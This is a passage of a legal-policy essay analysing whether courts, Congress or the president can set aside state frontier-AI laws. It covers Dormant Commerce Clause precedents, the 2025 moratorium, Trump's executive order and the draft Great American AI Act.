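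The pork opinion does leave room for the transport cases. Justice Gorsuch treated them as a distinct group, concerned with the arteries of commerce, and remarked that pigs are not trucks or trains. This preserves *Southern Pacific*, but Frazier then has to show that a frontier model is more like a means of transport than a product such as pork.

The resemblance is only partial. Trucks on the main route from Chicago to the west coast had to cross Iowa, so Iowa could hold up trade between other states. An AI developer could avoid New York and still reach customers in the other 49 states without a detour. Companies also pay for frontier models themselves, whereas governments built the highways. The training rule is again Frazier's best comparison, because it would control a product sold in other states just as Arizona's limit controlled trains running through California.

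Frazier's comparison works better for data centers and network cables, and he extends the second prong to data centers. He points to drone strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Persian Gulf region as a reason to build more of them in the United States, and concludes that hundreds of counties cannot be free to ban them. National security may well be a good reason for Congress to act. But land use is among the most local things governments regulate, so this example suggests the doctrine could take away far more state power than the AI laws alone would indicate.

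### Brandeis's second bus case

Eight years later, Brandeis ruled for the state in *Bradley v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1933), a U.S. Supreme Court case that Frazier has more trouble with. Bradley, a trucker, wanted to carry freight from Cleveland to Flint, Michigan. Ohio refused to give him a certificate for Route 20 because the road was already dangerously congested. Washington had denied Buck the same kind of certificate, and Ohio's refusal likewise kept an interstate carrier off the road.

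Brandeis explained that the two states had different purposes. Washington had wanted to prevent competition, and any gain in safety was incidental, while Ohio wanted to prevent accidents, and any effect on interstate commerce was incidental. He called safety regulation "primarily a state function". Frazier thinks Congress's silence may be a sign that the Constitution reserves a subject for national authority, but Brandeis drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that because Congress had not dealt with highway safety, states were free to require registration, licenses and insurance even from purely interstate drivers.

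Frazier thinks *Bradley* was probably a "misstep", because Ohio's evidence covered only about 2.5 miles of road. The evidence was thin, consisting of two traffic counts in a single city for a route of about 100 miles. But that is an objection only to how Brandeis applied his test. The state AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes and don't protect local companies from competition, so they look more like Ohio's refusal than Washington's.

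Frazier could answer in two ways. First, Arizona also claimed a safety purpose for its train law and lost, although the evidence in that case suggested that the law caused accidents. Second, Brandeis noted that Bradley could have asked for a different route. A developer facing a state rule on training would have no similar alternative to request, so *Bradley* is weaker support for such a rule than for a duty to publish or report.

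### Who decides which subjects need one rule?

Frazier's principle that some subjects require national uniformity goes back to *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852), which Oregon State University's *The Commerce Clause* reprints. The case concerned fees for piloting ships under an 1803 Pennsylvania law. The justices said that some subjects need a single rule and others need local variety. They put piloting in the second group and upheld the fees, but they didn't explain how to tell the two groups apart.

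Frazier would have courts ask whether a subject can tolerate "the cacophony of 50 different answers". He admits that the line between local and national subjects moves as the economy changes. He is confident that the governance of frontier models is a national subject, but supporters of the state laws dispute this, and they can point out that New York's and California's rules are largely compatible. To decide, a judge would have to estimate how much the differences between states burden commerce and what the local rules achieve. Pike balancing requires the same estimates, so the obstruction doctrine mostly moves the balancing to an earlier stage of the case.

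Justice Black objected to this role for judges in his dissent in *Southern Pacific*, saying the Court was acting as a "super-legislature". The Arizona trial had taken five and a half months and filled about 3,000 printed pages to decide whether legislators had been wrong about long trains. Black also pointed out that the Senate had passed a 70-car limit in 1937, that a House committee had let it die, and that Congress knew about Arizona's law throughout. He concluded that Congress had deliberately left the matter to the states. Judges would have even more difficulty assessing AI laws. Arizona's judges could at least compare the state's accident rate with that of Nevada, where trains could be any length, but no court has comparable figures for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

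Stone's majority opinion supports Frazier's argument about consent, replying that a state's own politics are unlikely to correct a law whose costs fall on outsiders. That is a good reason for judges to look closely at a law that mainly burdens companies elsewhere. The reasoning applies less to California, where OpenAI and Anthropic can lobby the legislature and the governor as local employers.

Frazier says that the obstruction doctrine's three prongs may not be the only ones, that each depends on a handful of cases, and that the doctrine needs "a far denser evidentiary foundation". He leaves it to others to ground the doctrine in the Constitution's text and original meaning, and accepts that their work could complicate it or reorder the prongs. He cites the major questions doctrine, under which federal agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast importance, as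 a precedent for this slow development. Yet he also concludes that the three prongs can already resolve the most pressing disputes over state AI laws. A judge who takes the pork majority's call for "extreme caution" seriously will probably want the denser foundation first.

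## Who can set aside state AI laws: Congress, the president or the courts?

Congress could preempt state AI laws without any new constitutional doctrine. It can name the state laws it displaces, which is called express preemption. Courts can also infer field preemption when a federal scheme is so thorough that Congress must have meant to leave states no room. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and the federal law, or when the state law would frustrate Congress's goals. Field and conflict preemption both require existing federal law, and Congress has not passed a general AI statute. The main proposals since 2025 have therefore relied on express preemption.

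### Congress's power over the AI market

Frazier argues that AI is interstate commerce, so Congress may write rules for it or just stop states from writing theirs. In *1,000 AI Bills*, a Lawfare article, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted a thousand AI bills introduced in just over four months, most of them in the states. Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He and Frazier asked Congress for either a national standard that expressly preempts state rules or a "learning period moratorium", which would pause new AI rules while Congress studied the subject.

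Congress almost certainly has the power to set aside state AI laws. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. A frontier model that a company sells in every state is a much easier case.

Frazier and Thierer also claim that Congress may bar states from regulating a subject before it decides what the federal rules should be. Their best precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce without creating a federal tax in their place. But that law blocked only certain taxes, not every state law about the internet. Another of their examples, a 2004 moratorium on rules for commercial human spaceflight, restricted federal regulators, so it is weak evidence of Congress's power over states.

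### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed a far broader moratorium on May 22, 2025, as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last category included software whose scores or recommendations materially influence human decisions.

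Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained the moratorium's exceptions in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a Q&A for R Street. States could still enforce laws that mainly removed obstacles to AI or streamlined permits. They could also charge reasonable fees and enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products, as long as the fees and laws treated AI like comparable systems without AI. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could instead strengthen its rules for all automated decision systems. That might not have worked, because the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name.

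The moratorium is hard to reconcile with Frazier's view that states may regulate how people use AI. For example, it would have blocked a state rule on how employers use AI to screen job applicants, unless the state applied the same rule to comparable non-AI systems. In the May article, Frazier and Thierer wanted few exceptions, such as for local decisions about governments' own use of algorithms in policing and education. They worried that even a city's ban on pricing algorithms could have national effects.

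Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium's main effect was to limit state authority. The Senate version tied the ban to federal money, including a $42 billion broadband program, and would have applied only to states that received new funds. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, as Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* recounts. In November, Republicans tried at the last minute to add preemption to the annual defense bill but failed, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

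### Frazier's own bill

That September, Frazier (2025) proposed a narrower measure in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, a model statute called the UNITE-AI Act. It would stop states for three years from regulating "AI innovation", meaning the design, training and general release of models, but would preserve most state laws on use. A state could ask the Commerce Department for a waiver if it showed a local need and little effect elsewhere, but its law would have to expire within 18 months unless the legislature renewed it under a new waiver. People and companies outside the state could sue to block a law that broke these rules.

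The draft contains no federal safety rules for developers. Under it, courts would still face the difficulty of weighing a law's burdens against its benefits. To decide whether a law regulates innovation or use, a court would consider whether the law requires changes to a model's design or training. It would also compare the law's interstate impact with its local benefits, which is very close to Pike balancing.

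The waivers fit awkwardly with Frazier's testimony to Congress five days earlier, which placed frontier models "exclusively" under national authority. If that authority were strictly exclusive, the Commerce Department could not lend any of it to Colorado. The more sensible reading of the testimony is that states may not regulate frontier development unless Congress lets them.

That reading would match settled law, under which Congress can permit state laws that the Dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. In *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers, because Congress had authorized such taxes. Congress could likewise let states set their own AI training rules. That would remove the Dormant Commerce Clause objection. It would also weaken, though not eliminate, Frazier's complaint that outsiders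 never voted for those rules, because their representatives in Congress would have approved the arrangement.

The testimony also treated the limits on states and the powers of Congress as one question, while Frazier separates them in the July 2026 Cato paper. The distinction matters little in practice for frontier models, because Congress can regulate them under the Commerce Clause anyway. It could matter for something like a school's rules on homework. In a shorter post published the same day, Frazier wrote that some AI issues need national attention, some belong exclusively to the states, and some can be handled by both.

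### Can Congress block state rules and replace them with nothing?

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports gambling. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not command state legislatures. Critics of the 2025 moratorium thought it issued such a command, since under the House text "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" the laws it covered.

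In *Moratoria After Murphy*, an essay for the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Riggs replies that the phrasing doesn't matter. The airline deregulation statute also says that a state "may not enact or enforce" certain laws, and the *Murphy* Court approved of that statute because it gives airlines a right against state interference. Riggs thinks a moratorium could likewise give everyone a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state AI laws.

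A harder objection is that Congress must replace the state rules it removes with federal ones. *Murphy* described the airlines' freedom as subject to federal constraints, and a moratorium alone would add none. Riggs answers that a right can exist without a regulatory scheme, as the right to free speech does. Suppose Congress replaced state drug labels with a federal label, then repealed the federal label but kept the ban on state ones. The repeal would remove a duty from drug companies, and it is difficult to see how that could turn a valid law into a command to the states. Courts also already strike down state laws under the Dormant Commerce Clause when no federal rules exist, as Riggs points out, and Congress can surely bar such laws by statute.

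Riggs is probably right, though no case settles the question. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for having too little federal regulation alongside it, but that is partly because Congress, as Riggs concedes, usually supplies some.

A moratorium that covered only new laws would raise another problem. If California banned students from using AI to write essays before the cutoff and Montana tried to do so afterwards, only California's ban would apply. It would then be odd to say that Congress had given all Americans a right to use AI for essays. Riggs answers that Congress would have given them a right against later state laws, not a right to write essays with AI. The House text avoided the problem because it covered both old and new laws. Riggs advises Congress to make the theory explicit by granting people immunity from liability under the state laws it wants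 to block. Frazier's draft bill still addresses its ban to the states, but it also gives outsiders a right to sue, which would help in court.

Riggs thinks Congress has the power to broadly preempt state AI laws without setting a federal standard, but that doing so would be a bad idea. This supports Frazier on the law but doesn't answer the policy objection that a moratorium might leave frontier developers with no safety rules written for them.

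### Trump's executive order

After Congress declined to act, President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and a month later he signed an executive order on the subject, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and encouraged agencies to look into withholding federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The department announced its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026.

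In *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach*, Frazier defended the order for leaving the rules for AI development to Congress and the rules for its use to the states. He compared state laws on use to speed limits and driver's licenses, and state laws on development to meddling with the engine. He noted that the order did not contest state authority over child safety, data centers or state agencies' own use of AI. He also argued that the Task Force gives the attorney general a new priority but no new power, since the federal government could always challenge unconstitutional state laws.

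That is a fair description of the Task Force, but it also shows how little the order can do. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that a president cannot preempt state law without a statute from Congress, and that a decision to sue cannot replace one. Frazier can hardly disagree, since he writes that Congress alone has the authority to make these decisions. The Task Force therefore has to win under existing law, which for frontier models mostly means the Dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine under which the pork producers lost. On the threat to withhold funding, the essay points out that Congress must authorize conditions on federal grants, that the conditions must relate to the grant's purpose, and that states must be able to understand them in advance. Frazier's defense doesn't discuss this threat.

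The Justice Department may not be able to bring some of these cases. Writing about a leaked draft of the order, Notice & Comment observed that the plaintiffs in Dormant Commerce Clause cases are typically private businesses that have lost money, and rarely if ever the federal government. It argued that courts should refuse to hear many such suits from the department, because they would let the president take over decisions about commerce that the Constitution gives to Congress. This objection offers the states limited protection, since an AI company burdened by a state law can still sue.

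The executive branch has more power when Congress has already given it a statute to use. On June 12, 2026, the administration invoked export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely, and calls the legal basis potentially questionable. Even if the action was lawful, it restricted one company's model and left every state's AI law in force.

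### *xAI v. Weiser*

The first prominent test came from Colorado, where xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over SB 24-205, the law against algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued, among other things, that the law violated the Commerce Clause. The Justice Department supported the challenge on equal protection grounds rather than on Frazier's theory. Equal protection is the constitutional guarantee against unjustified unequal treatment by a state. Congress has expressly allowed the U.S. attorney general to join some equal protection suits, which may explain the choice.

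Enforcement was then paused, and Colorado replaced the law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The challengers got much of what they wanted without a ruling on the Commerce Clause. The case would have been an imperfect test of Frazier's argument anyway, because the old law mostly regulated the use of AI.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a Dormant Commerce Clause challenge to a state frontier model law. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January, but the main duties under the New York and Illinois laws have yet to begin. Until a court decides a case brought by a developer or the Task Force, predictions about these laws have to rely on rulings about other industries, such as pork, trains and generic drugs.

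### The Great American AI Act

The most serious federal proposal so far is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

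Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would set federal rules in place of the state laws it displaced. Developers of frontier models would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Bullock says parts of these requirements copy California's SB 53 almost word for word. Licensed outside auditors would assess whether each company's precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, would become a regulator with $100 million a year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft also covers workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards.

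For three years, Obernolte and Trahan's draft would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Laws of general application and laws on "post-deployment activities" would survive. Frazier's UNITE-AI Act draws a similar line for the same period. The main difference is that the draft would give the federal government rules to enforce during those three years.

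Some commentators think this clause would set aside only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with future laws like them. On that reading, Congress would be replacing state transparency and audit rules with stronger federal ones, which Bullock would consider a very reasonable compromise.

Bullock doubts that courts would read it so narrowly. The draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and the evaluations a company carries out before release. It also uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The federal spam law instead uses "expressly regulating", and it displaces a state law only if that law's text names the forbidden subject. Bullock therefore expects judges to consider a state law's practical effect. A chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model might be preempted even if the legislature wrote it as a rule for operators.

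His main authority is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses handled in ways it considered inhumane. A federal statute barred states from regulating slaughterhouse operations, and the Supreme Court held that it preempted the sales ban because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. The justices reasoned that a state could otherwise impose any rule it liked by phrasing it as a ban on sales. California won the Proposition 12 case eleven years later with a sales ban, but *Harris* involved a federal statute on the subject. If Congress passed an express preemption clause for AI, a developer could use it to argue that a state law is a disguised rule about training. That argument is very uncertain under the Dormant Commerce Clause.

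On Bullock's reading, the clause would almost certainly cover Colorado's SB 189, California's AB 2013, and a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's. The word "specifically" gives the narrow reading some support, and the exception for activities after deployment must protect something. But Bullock's reading seems more likely to be right for laws that a company can satisfy only during training. If the sponsors intend the narrow reading, they could add a sentence saying so.

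### What the states stand to lose

State legislators object to more than the wording. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a 2025 reply to Frazier and Thierer on state senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York State Senate page, accuses them of exaggerating the costs of regulation and minimizing the costs of having none. It predicts years of lawsuits over the claim that AI is part of interstate commerce. That prediction seems wrong about Congress's basic power to regulate AI, but the disagreement over a single phrase in the Great American AI Act suggests that the scope of a preemption law would leave plenty to litigate.

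Opponents of the 2025 moratorium also said it would stop states from protecting their residents' health and safety for a decade. Frazier and Thierer replied that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply. Those laws can compensate people or punish a company after something goes wrong, but they generally don't require a developer to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe or to report a near miss. Such requirements are most of what the frontier laws add.

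Bullock worries most that the draft would block many of the stronger laws he expects states to pass from 2027 to 2029 as models become more dangerous. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so the country could be stuck with rules written for the models of 2026. He thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good, but he calls its federal framework the best yet proposed and wants Congress to fix the bill rather than abandon it.

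Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reported that on July 23 House members introduced a stand-alone bipartisan bill drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. By mid-September more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI development, but McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) warned that regulation might take a while. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Late that month, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From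 The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Congress had not preempted state frontier AI laws by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the change in control could bring a federal standard. A bill setting that standard would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
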